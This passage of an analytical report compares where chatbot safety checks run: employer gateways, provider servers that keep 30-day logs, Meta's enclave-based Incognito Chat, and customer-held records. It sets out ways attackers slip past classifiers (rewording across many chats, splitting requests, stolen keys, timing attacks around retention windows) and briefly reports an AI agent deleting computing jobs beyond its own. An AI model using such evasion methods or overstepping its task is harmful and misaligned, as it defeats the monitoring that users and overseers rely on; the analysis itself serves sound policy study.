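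The one operator that saw no unapproved use had blocked AI tools early and comprehensively. Blocking may have worked, but a ban also makes it harder for an employer to notice unapproved use. Several managers thought that bans push staff onto personal devices, and one pointed out that anybody can photograph a screen. IT administrators can install what they like, so they are another exception to the claim that employees can't skip the filter. Many of the operators therefore gave staff an approved tool, most often Microsoft Copilot, hoping they would stop using others.

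### The Copilot fault

An approved tool can leak as well. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 400 security managers for BlackFog, a security company. In the survey, 47% said that AI tools had exposed sensitive data. Of the organisations with an incident, 77% said that an approved tool was involved. The survey can't show how serious these cases were. A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook and Word, is a more detailed example of how a rule for an approved tool can fail.

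Copilot answers questions using the emails and files that a company already keeps with Microsoft. When the clerk asks it about a patient, the letter doesn't cross the hospital's network on its way to an outside AI company, so the hospital's gateway has nothing to redact. The hospital can instead label emails as confidential and set a DLP rule to keep labelled items away from Copilot, but it relies on Microsoft's servers to enforce that rule.

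On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that such rules should have excluded. In a notice quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft admitted that messages with a confidential label were "being incorrectly processed". *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes an advisory saying that a coding error had let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The rules seem to have worked in other folders, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include the incoming emails they answer. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

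For nearly three weeks, Copilot summarised emails that a rule was supposed to keep from the AI system, whoever was asking. Microsoft conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended. In a statement to Windows Report for *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, it said that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. That is a fair point about people, since Copilot was summarising emails for the person who had written them, but it doesn't address the AI system's own access to the emails.

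Customers could easily miss the failure. The Office 365 for IT Pros article reports that its writer, whose own organisation was affected, learned of it from a reader's comment. After the fix, Copilot told him that it had found an email about his test project but couldn't disclose the contents, so Copilot reveals that the email exists even when the rule works. Users now get a standard message when a rule restricts what Copilot can use. A 2026 Microsoft notice to administrators lists the cases the message covers, including prompts containing sensitive information and web searches that a rule forbids.

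A hospital's own gateway could have faults like this too, but the hospital can send it a test letter every morning and read exactly what comes out. With Copilot, the hospital can only ask questions and judge from the answers.

### The employer as reader

The main objection to gateway checks is that they let the hospital see the clerk's private messages. A proxy that decrypts chatbot traffic to catch a discharge letter can also read her question about a miscarriage or her draft of a complaint about her manager. Her employer can do more with that knowledge than the AI company can, because it decides whether she keeps her job.

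Much of what a hospital clerk types into a chatbot at work belongs to someone else. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, points out that workplace use puts at risk the data of third parties such as patients and customers, as well as the user's own. The clerk has no right to take chances with a patient's private information. The hospital promised to keep it confidential, and it has to be able to do so even when an employee is tired or careless.

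This is a good argument for searching outgoing text for patients' details, but it doesn't justify keeping everything the clerk writes. A hospital could decrypt only its traffic to AI sites, block a message and tell her why, and record that the message contained a medical record number without recording the message itself. PayPal's usage records show that a company can run a large gateway without permanently storing prompts. The records still identify who made each request, including refused ones, and the gateway can send managers summaries of staff who reach spending limits, so a worker's habits remain visible even if her prompts aren't kept.

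In the Australian interviews, many managers preferred monitoring AI use to blocking it. They thought monitoring was gentler because it lets them talk to staff and suggest a safer tool, and some worried that heavy restrictions would damage trust. But giving staff this freedom means reading more of what they write. An employer can block a chatbot's address without reading any prompts, while one that allows the chatbot and looks for sensitive uploads has to inspect what people type. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed only people in senior or specialist roles, so their study can't show how the staff being monitored feel about it.

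A gateway also needs an organisation to run it. When someone uses a chatbot at home, no employer's gateway sits between her and the AI provider, whether she is describing her own illness or asking for help with a cyberattack. Only her own device or the provider can check what she sends.

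## The case for checking on the provider's servers and keeping the records

Every request to a cloud chatbot has to reach the provider in a form the model can read. Supporters of checking on the provider's servers argue that a safety check there doesn't expose the text to another company. The user also can't switch the check off or study its code.

The provider's servers also allow a kind of check that can't run on a laptop or at a gateway, because it uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works through a text. These exist only on the machines that run the model. Anthropic uses such a check against hacking in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 and at the time the most capable model it had offered to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by looking at the activations. It passes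 anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained on examples of forbidden exchanges. The probe's and classifier's results together determine whether to block the exchange.

### From the prompt to the closed account

A full server-side system has seven steps, and only some of them need a record of what people wrote.

| Step | What happens | Does it need stored text? |
|---|---|---|
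| Input classifier | A program judges the prompt before the model answers | No |
| Model | The model writes a reply, or refuses | No |
| Output classifier | A program judges the reply and can stop it | No |
| Log | The provider saves the prompt and the reply | This is the store |
| Automated review | Software compares saved requests across sessions and accounts | Yes |
| Human review | A reviewer reads conversations that the software flagged | Yes |
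| Enforcement | The provider closes an account, adjusts its classifiers or informs the authorities | Usually, as evidence |

A provider can run the first three steps and discard the text as soon as it replies. OpenAI keeps nothing that customers send to its moderation service, which labels text as harmful or harmless. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) still have their prompts checked this way. When the classifiers on Fable 5 detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

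Some serious misuse can be detected from a single item. Anthropic compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material and uses a classifier to find new material. From January to June 2026, it made 12,614 reports based on the fingerprints, 2,018 based on the classifier and 193 for other reasons, such as grooming and trafficking. Almost 99% of the reports came from checks that don't need a record of earlier requests, though this is partly because grooming takes many messages and is harder to recognise than an image. A provider that discards nearly everything may still keep what its checks detect. OpenAI, for example, retains an image that its classifier flags as possible child abuse so that a person can review it, even if the customer has ZDR.

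### What one request doesn't show

A check that stores nothing between messages can still follow a long conversation, because the model usually receives the whole exchange with each new message. Anthropic tested this on 410 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs, which tested similar safeguards from outside, found that they reacted to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together.

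An attacker can get around a check limited to one conversation by opening another. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. A hospital's IT staff might ask both questions in the same week. Seeing the questions together gives the provider a reason to look further, but it doesn't show who is asking.

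Someone whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. Suppose each variant has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A check that keeps no records evaluates each request separately, while one that keeps them can compare the 300 nearly identical requests and detect the repeated attempts.

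The third reason is that credentials can be stolen. Suppose a thief copies the hospital's API key, the password its programs use to reach the model, from one of the hospital's software suppliers. The thief can then send requests straight to the provider, bypassing the hospital's gateway. These requests look like the hospital's own unless the provider can compare them with what the hospital normally sends.

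Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) concludes from cases like these that it isn't enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it. When someone discovers a new way round the classifiers, the provider can also search the past month's stored text for people who had already used it. Staff can read stored requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake and correct the errors.

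Some of this detection doesn't require the full text of requests. Counting blocked requests per account would expose the crudest rewording attack, and a change in timing or volume may reveal a stolen key. TryHackMe, a cybersecurity training company, says Anthropic detected distillation campaigns mainly through patterns across thousands of accounts, such as synchronised timing. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. The case for keeping text is stronger when an attacker spreads ordinary-looking requests over many accounts, because no single account then has an unusual count and the provider has to compare what the requests are about.

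### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to approved partners, at first mostly organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also introduced a rule that it would retain all prompts and replies for both versions for 30 days. The rule applies on every platform that sells them, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and covers business customers that had negotiated zero data retention. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to *Covered Models*, its help page listing the models under the rule, on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Other Claude models stayed under customers' existing terms.

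The rule changed nothing for people with personal accounts, because Anthropic already kept their chats. It also didn't force ZDR customers to give up ZDR in every workspace. A hospital could turn retention on in one workspace to use Fable 5 and leave it off in another, where an older model handled patients' letters.

Besides rewording attacks, Anthropic cited state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which it said its classifiers could recognise only by looking across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything but safety. By default, nobody at the company can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic gives a flag from its automated systems as an example of what allows access, so there may be other grounds. Software deletes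 the text after 30 days unless the automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, flagged content can be kept for up to two years.

### The reaction

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned the advisory firm's clients that using the new models cancelled a negotiated zero-data-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles it keeps secret, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have held a copy of the questions.

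Anthropic says customers generally understood the security argument, but many in regulated industries found the rule hard to work with. Some hold legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders under those rules, however closely it supervises them. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts.

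In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that the rule could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. The following week, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse without showing customers' prompts to the company's staff.

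On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let business customers keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software scans them. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their internal applications. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) overstates the change in its headline. As The Stack pointed out, customers in the new scheme still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, and 30 days remains the default for everyone else.

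The temporary exception is awkward for Anthropic's argument. Less than three weeks after calling stored records essential, the company agreed to do without them for some of its largest customers. It can reply that these are known organisations, that the classifiers still check every request, and that it can withdraw the exception if someone misuses it. But a thief with a stolen key looks like a known organisation, and that risk was one of the company's reasons for storing the data.

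### What providers keep by default

The dispute over 30-day retention involved businesses that had negotiated shorter periods. Providers often keep consumers' chats much longer. The table shows the retention periods at three large providers in late 2026.

| Service | Default period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal duties, security or abuse |
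| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed, if the user allows training; up to 2 years for flagged chats |
| Gemini app, personal accounts | 18 months | 72 hours if the user turns off activity saving; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |
| OpenAI's API, for businesses | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | None for approved ZDR customers; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
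| Claude Fable and Mythos, for businesses | 30 days | Longer for flagged content or legal duties; temporary ZDR for eligible customers |
| Other Claude models, for businesses | As the customer's agreement and settings provide | ZDR for eligible customers |

OpenAI, too, limits its ZDR promise. With written notice, it can make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. In one form of this restriction, it may keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Anthropic made retention the rule for its strongest models and then granted exceptions, whereas OpenAI offers ZDR but can suspend it.

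### What stored records have caught

There is little published evidence that records catch misuse that single-request checks miss, and most of it comes from Anthropic. The most direct account is in its August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, staff or clients, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Such cases directly support keeping records, but outsiders can't check them because the evidence is in customers' private traffic.

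Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, and they probably needed records of many sessions to do so. In another case, criminals used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That period fits within a 30-day window, but a monitor that takes three weeks to notice a stolen key does little to protect the victims.

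Only one of the cases, which involved distillation, used a Fable or Mythos model. In the others, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the June rule doesn't cover. The report therefore supports keeping records in general, but it doesn't show what Anthropic gained by extending retention to customers who had ZDR. Anthropic could show this by publishing the number of attacks it found in those customers' stored traffic that its real-time classifiers had missed. Fable 5's classifiers may miss few attacks. In Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker that could split a hacking task into small pieces, and go back and retry when blocked, completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. The low rate on Fable 5 didn't depend on stored logs.

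Supporters of retention can point out that the classifiers will sometimes fail. Within hours of getting access to Fable 5, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way to get it to answer single questions about hacking. Anthropic says it aims to make such methods slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, and keeping a log gives it time to do that.

Keeping transcripts lets a provider look for misuse after a check has failed, as an accident at Anthropic shows. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges in that time. The same setting also turned off the recording of flags, so reviewers got no alerts. Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could later check them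 with a newer model. Excluding authorised testing, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

Without the transcripts, the company would have had no way to find out. In a separate incident, an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee whose use wasn't logged deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The contractor review is a weaker argument for the June rule than it seems, because the contractors were working for Anthropic and their transcripts went back almost a year. If the company had kept transcripts for only 30 days, it could have re-examined just the last month of an eleven-month failure.

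Anthropic's willingness to lose customers over the rule suggests that it believes its own argument, although it also has a commercial interest in catching competitors who copy its models. OpenAI's position is stronger evidence, because OpenAI was selling ZDR as an advantage over Anthropic and had good reason to say that checking one request at a time was enough. Instead, it said that it too needs to see requests over time. The two companies agree that some kind of memory is needed, but their agreement doesn't settle whether anyone at the provider has to be able to read it.

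## The case for server checks that hide content from the provider

A safety check needs software that can read the prompt, but the provider's staff don't necessarily have to read it. Two kinds of server-side check depend on this distinction. In one, the model and its safety classifiers run inside an enclave. In the other, the model runs on ordinary servers, but the customer controls the stored records that the provider's software scans for slow attacks. Supporters of both designs want to hide the text from the provider's employees while still using a large model and a check the user can't remove.

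With an enclave, the provider's server receives the prompt, but nobody at the provider can read it if the enclave works. Customer-held records hide less, because the provider still has access to the prompt while its model processes it. The provider gives up only the ability to keep a copy that its staff can read.

### A private question to Meta AI

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. WhatsApp encrypts messages between people end to end, but until then Meta had received questions to Meta AI in readable form. The new mode runs on Private Processing, a system Meta had already used to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes how a request travels through the system.

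Suppose the hospital clerk is at home and asks about her own blood test. Her phone first gets an anonymous credential, a token that proves she is a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. Each credential works a limited number of times, so Meta can cap how much anyone uses the service.

The phone then sends its opening message through a relay owned by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. The relay can read the phone's network address but not the message. It removes the address and forwards the message to Meta's gateway, which checks the token and picks an enclave. Because the gateway can't identify the sender, a dishonest employee can't steer the clerk's chats to a machine they have tampered with.

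Before sending the question, the phone requests proof of which code the enclave is running, a step called *remote attestation*. The server's AMD processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has started and signs the fingerprint with a secret key unique to that chip. The phone traces the signature back to AMD's root key, which is stored in the app. It also checks that the proof contains a random number it just sent, so nobody can pass off an old proof as a new one, and that the fingerprint appears in a log that Cloudflare keeps. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the question.

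If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only it and the enclave hold, so Meta's other systems carry the question without being able to read it. Inside the enclave, the software decrypts the question, and the model writes a reply or refuses. Safety classifiers run there too. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) names one of them, Llama Guard 2, which looks for harmful content in prompts and replies and can trigger a refusal even when the model would have answered. The clerk sees the refusal, but Meta doesn't learn of it. Meta's system also hides the size of the traffic to its classifiers, because someone watching the network could otherwise guess a classifier's result.

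The enclave discards the text after it replies. It has no database, so the phone resends the whole conversation with each new message, and the conversation is gone when the clerk closes the chat. Meta can't train on it, show it to a reviewer or hand it to a court. If she wants Meta to look at a bad answer, she can report the chat, which sends Meta a readable copy.

### What the auditors found

Two security firms examined Private Processing for Meta in 2025. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days reviewing the message-summarising service, including the relay, the attestation, the log and the configuration of the enclave. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group's source code review confirmed that the system kept no messages. NCC Group also noted that the user's anonymity depends on Meta and the relay not combining their data.

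Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One of these was that the attestation had no guarantee of freshness, the weakness that the phone's random number addresses. Another of these was that the hypervisor, the program on the host machine that manages the enclave, could give the enclave false descriptions of the hardware and use them to read protected memory. The full report from Trail of Bits adds that an attacker could compromise the enclave by inserting their own settings, and that the attestation didn't tie the enclave to Meta's machines, so a genuine AMD server belonging to someone else might have passed.

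Several of these faults arose because the enclave takes in files and settings that its fingerprint does not cover. These come from the host machine, which a malicious insider may control. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that every input the fingerprint omits is a potential vulnerability, and that enclaves are no "silver bullet". It also reports that Meta has patched the flaws that broke WhatsApp's privacy model. Meta's white paper now describes defences that match several of the findings, including a log of the chips the company has authorised.

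The audits are good evidence that Meta implemented the design and repaired serious mistakes in it. They are weaker evidence about the product the clerk uses, because both firms did their work before Incognito Chat existed and Meta releases a new version of the enclave's base software about every week. Assurance about later versions depends on the log and on researchers who examine what it records.

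### What the user still has to trust

A flaw in the AMD or Nvidia processors could expose the text. AMD doesn't guarantee that its technology stops side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as patterns of memory use. The Nvidia chips that run the model don't encrypt their memory or, when a large model needs several chips, the links between them. Meta argues that the links are too fast to tap with equipment now on sale, and says it is evaluating newer hardware that encrypts them. In its 2025 engineering post, Meta conceded that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections of enclaves and that physical attacks on its machines might do the same.

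An attack of that kind is much harder than opening a log file. An insider would also struggle to target a particular user, because the relay hides who sent each request. But some features use the relay only while Meta's system selects an enclave, then send the encrypted traffic directly, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. For those features, Meta relies on choosing the enclave at random from many machines and strictly limiting retries.

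The log makes a change in the software visible but doesn't prevent it. If Meta published a version that copied conversations, the phone would accept it as long as its fingerprint was in Cloudflare's log. Protection then depends on researchers obtaining that version and finding the copying. Meta gives the program files to eligible researchers, sometimes about 90 days later when they contain security fixes that suppliers haven't yet announced. Trail of Bits also found that outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's software exactly, which makes it harder to confirm what a file does. Meta also writes the app that performs all the checks on the clerk's phone.

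Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private, although the log contains their fingerprints. A researcher can therefore confirm that the enclave is running a logged safety classifier, but can't examine what it refuses or tell whether it is too strict or too lax.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, follows the same pattern. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production version to a log, and its devices will communicate only with servers whose fingerprints match. Apple also released a virtual research environment in which anyone can test its claims, whereas Meta's offer is limited to eligible researchers. Wider access matters because a log protects users only if somebody reads it.

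### Leaving the records with the customer

Incognito Chat has no memory, so it can't detect misuse that shows only across many requests. If someone rewords a forbidden question in 300 new chats, the enclave can't tell that they all come from the same person. Christakis and Swire describe a temporary block for users who keep trying to get past the safeguards, but carrying the block over to new chats would need a memory outside the enclave, such as on the user's phone. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their business schemes to keep such a memory without letting their staff read it.

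OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and began rolling it out in phases on 22 September. The consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* summarises the implementation guide. When a classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule picks it, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer may not set the storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location.

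If the software finds a worrying pattern, OpenAI receives a label giving the type of activity and its severity, and the customer receives the full alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff can't open the content even when the software has flagged it, apart from images of possible child abuse. OpenAI can use the label to decide whether to act against an account. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to send the relevant text.

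In another version, OpenAI stores the records. The announcement described content encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The company's developer documentation lists a similar arrangement, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI can impose on particular customers for particular models after written notice. This arrangement keeps flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted logs, which no one reviews unless the law requires it. A hospital that negotiated zero data retention could therefore have some of its clerks' prompts stored on OpenAI's servers.

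Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alternative to its 30-day rule, also stores activity data in the customer's own cloud account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The software scans a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Customers can choose to control the storage, the encryption keys and the reviewing, or only some of these. The scheme is free, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage and traffic.

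| | Incognito Chat | Private Safety Processing, with zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is afterwards | Nowhere | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage |
| What the system keeps | Nothing | Flagged and sampled exchanges | Activity data for a rolling window |
| How long | Until the reply | 30 days | Accounts differ |
| Who can hold the keys | The phone and the enclave | The customer | The customer |
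| What the provider learns | That someone made a request | Type and severity of an alert | No signal to Anthropic announced |
| Who investigates | Nobody, unless the user reports the chat | The customer | The customer |

The DeepLearning.AI article says that Anthropic's 30-day window will still apply, while The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't stated how long the window is. If it were a week, an attacker who knew that could wait eight days between steps.

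OpenAI's choice to store only flagged and sampled exchanges means customers don't have to keep a copy of everything, but it also weakens the check. Suppose the system samples one request in 20 and an attacker spreads an attack over 20 requests that each look innocent. The chance that it stores at least two of them is about 26%, and with fewer than two it can't find a pattern. The scheme therefore relies on the first classifier to flag anything slightly odd, but a classifier that sensitive would also fill the customer's storage with ordinary work.

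Anthropic planned a later start than OpenAI. Its access request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased release to eligible customers, with a goal of broad availability in the autumn, and states that applying doesn't guarantee access.

### How software reads what its operator can't

No practical method lets software find a suspicious pattern in encrypted records at this scale, so something has to decrypt them first. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objected in early September that a promise about what employees can see doesn't cover what the company's systems can see, and that neither company had explained how its software would read the data.

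How well the records are hidden from the provider depends on where the scanning software runs. If it runs in the hospital's own cloud account, the stored text never has to leave the hospital's control. If it runs in an enclave at the provider, the hospital's key service can release the key only to a program with the right fingerprint, much as the clerk's phone checks Meta's servers. If it runs on the provider's ordinary machines, those machines briefly decrypt the records, and access rules keep the staff out. In that last case, the hospital relies on the provider's promise to follow the rules, as with the retention policies that customers had found insufficient.

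The companies' statements don't make clear which arrangement they use. In a post quoted in the DeepLearning.AI article, Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "automated systems we provide to you", which suggests software running on the customer's side. But the head of security at Wells Fargo, a bank that helped shape the scheme, says in Help Net Security's report that the bank keeps custody of the data while "Anthropic operates the detection".

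Convective reports that when a customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. The scanning software must then need the customer's key too, so a customer could presumably stop the scanning by withdrawing it. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, names encryption, enclaves and remote attestation as ways to run safety checks without routine human access, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper, so outside experts have a design to examine.

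According to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the design feasible because security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation. He thinks verification is the hard part, and adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. OpenAI's index is part of that stored information. Its alerts also reveal something to OpenAI, since a label such as "biology, high severity" gives a clue about a drug company's research even if nobody reads any of it. By early September neither company had published an independent audit of its scheme, while Meta had two for Private Processing.

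### Investigating without reading

The most practical objection to all these designs is that a company can't learn from misuse it can't read. An enclave leaves no stored requests that staff could use to correct classifiers or find earlier uses of a new trick. Christakis and Swire accept that improvements will be slower and less precise when they depend on seeing how people use a chatbot. They also expect classifiers inside an enclave to miss what classifiers miss elsewhere, such as harmful requests that users disguise as fiction or build up over many turns.

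Supporters of these checks reply that the provider has other data for improving its classifier. It can train on public, licensed and synthetic data and study the chats that users report. A company that also runs an ordinary chatbot can learn about new jailbreaks there and install the improved classifier in the enclave. That is a fairly strong answer for common jailbreaks, since attackers share them and try them on many services. It is weaker for an attacker who works only in the private mode, because he won't report his own chats.

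Customer-held records allow more follow-up. If Anthropic improves its detector, it could in principle run the new version over the records in the hospital's storage, which nobody can do with an Incognito Chat. The hospital's security team can also read the flagged exchange and ask the clerk about it. The team knows far better than Anthropic whether she had a reason to ask about remote access tools, and the rules on patients' details already allow this kind of review. Anthropic says customers in regulated industries asked for their own staff to do this work.

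The same arrangement moves work and power to the customer. As Help Net Security notes, a firm that adopts the scheme has to staff the alert queue. A large bank can do this at any hour, but a small clinic may leave a warning about a stolen key unread until Monday. The scheme also assumes that the customer wants to find the misuse. This holds when a thief is using the customer's key or an employee is breaking the rules, but if the company itself is the attacker, the flag goes to the people running the attack. OpenAI's label gives the provider some protection against such a customer, and Anthropic can reject suspicious applicants when it decides who is eligible.

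Honest customers can also have problems when the provider sees only a label and not the text behind it. If OpenAI's software repeatedly marked a hospital's poison-control research as a severe biological risk, OpenAI's staff couldn't read the exchanges to see the mistake. The hospital could appeal, but it might have to send OpenAI the prompts it joined the scheme to protect.

### Not knowing as a legal advantage

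A provider that can't read conversations may also find it easier to avoid blame for them. Christakis and Swire call this "no knowledge, no liability". Recent lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known. They include suits filed against OpenAI in April 2026 over deaths in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and cases over the suicides of minors. Careful monitoring creates a record that plaintiffs can use against the company. An enclave removes that record, and with it much of the evidence of what the company knew.

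This gives a provider a reason unrelated to users' privacy to adopt the design. The design can also leave people who are harmed without evidence. Meta's model writes half of every Incognito Chat, so the company produces text it can't inspect. If that text encouraged someone to hurt themselves, Meta would have no transcript, and because the chat disappears when the user leaves it, the family might not have one either.

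Christakis and Swire answer that plaintiffs could still argue that a company should have known enough to prevent the harm. They suggest moving accountability to the design stage, where the company decides what its classifiers look for and when the model refuses. A court could then ask whether the safeguards were reasonable when Meta installed them, as it might with a car's brakes. The log would help by showing which version of a classifier was running on a given day. But a court or regulator would also need to test that classifier, and Meta keeps its models private. Until someone can compel access to them, a victim would have little evidence to bring to court under this proposal.

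The police also lose a source of information. OpenAI has passed some threatening conversations to the authorities, and critics blame it for not doing so in the Tumbler Ridge case. Meta can't make such a referral from an Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire reply that investigators now have more evidence than ever from location records, device data and cloud backups, and have no interest in most users' conversations. Their reply is stronger for solving crimes than for preventing them, because the police seldom look at someone's location records until they have a reason to suspect that person.

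### People without a storage account

Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations. So when a clerk asks about her blood test from her personal ChatGPT account, the consumer terms apply. Even if she uses a "temporary" chat, which doesn't appear in her history, OpenAI receives it in readable form and may keep it for up to 30 days.

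The business schemes wouldn't transfer easily to personal accounts. Few individuals have both a cloud storage account and a security team. More importantly, the schemes work because the organisation that holds the records is usually different from the person who misuses the model. With a personal account, the user would also be the one holding the records, so an attacker would keep the evidence against himself and receive the alerts about it.

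Enclaves suit individuals better, but Meta AI keeps no memory between Incognito Chats, which makes it less useful for managing a long illness or preparing a court case. Christakis and Swire suggest that the user's device might store the memory instead, and the phone already resends the conversation with every message. Other companies could offer the same protection. Confer, a service from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, already runs its AI models in enclaves, and Christakis and Swire think engineering is no longer the obstacle for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

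OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to hesitate over such checks, because both say they must see requests over time to catch serious attackers. An enclave could meet that need by keeping encrypted records that only approved code could open. To be of use against an attacker, though, it would have to alert someone when it found a suspicious pattern. No person could then read a user's requests, but the enclave could still report the user.

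## What privacy is left after the provider has the data

A filter on the provider's servers can keep a patient's name from reviewers, engineers who train models and anyone who later steals the logs, but the provider has still received the name. Critics conclude that filtering data after it arrives gives users no privacy from the provider.

When a filter on the provider's servers removes a name from a message, the company's software still holds the name for a moment, and the company decides what the software does with it. Staff mostly see messages later, in logs, samples and search results, so a filter that runs before logging usually keeps the name from them. That protection could end if the company or a court changes what the servers keep.

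### One message, four places to check it

Suppose a nurse types this into a chatbot on a hospital computer: "Maria Keller has atrial fibrillation and failing kidneys. What dose of apixaban should she get?" A filter can remove the name, but it has to leave the diagnosis and the drug, because the model can't answer without them. What remains is listed in the table as the "nameless question". The table is based on the assumptions that the filter catches the name, that the hospital reads the traffic only when it runs the check itself, and that the provider keeps logs except when it uses an enclave.

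| Where the check runs | Employer | Provider's staff | A court | A thief | A training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's computer | Nothing, unless the tool reports to the hospital | Nameless question | Nameless question from the provider; full message from the computer, if it saved a copy | Same as a court | Nameless question, if the terms allow training |
| The hospital's gateway | Full message | Nameless question | Nameless question from the provider; full message from the hospital, if it kept one | Same as a court | Nameless question, if the terms allow training |
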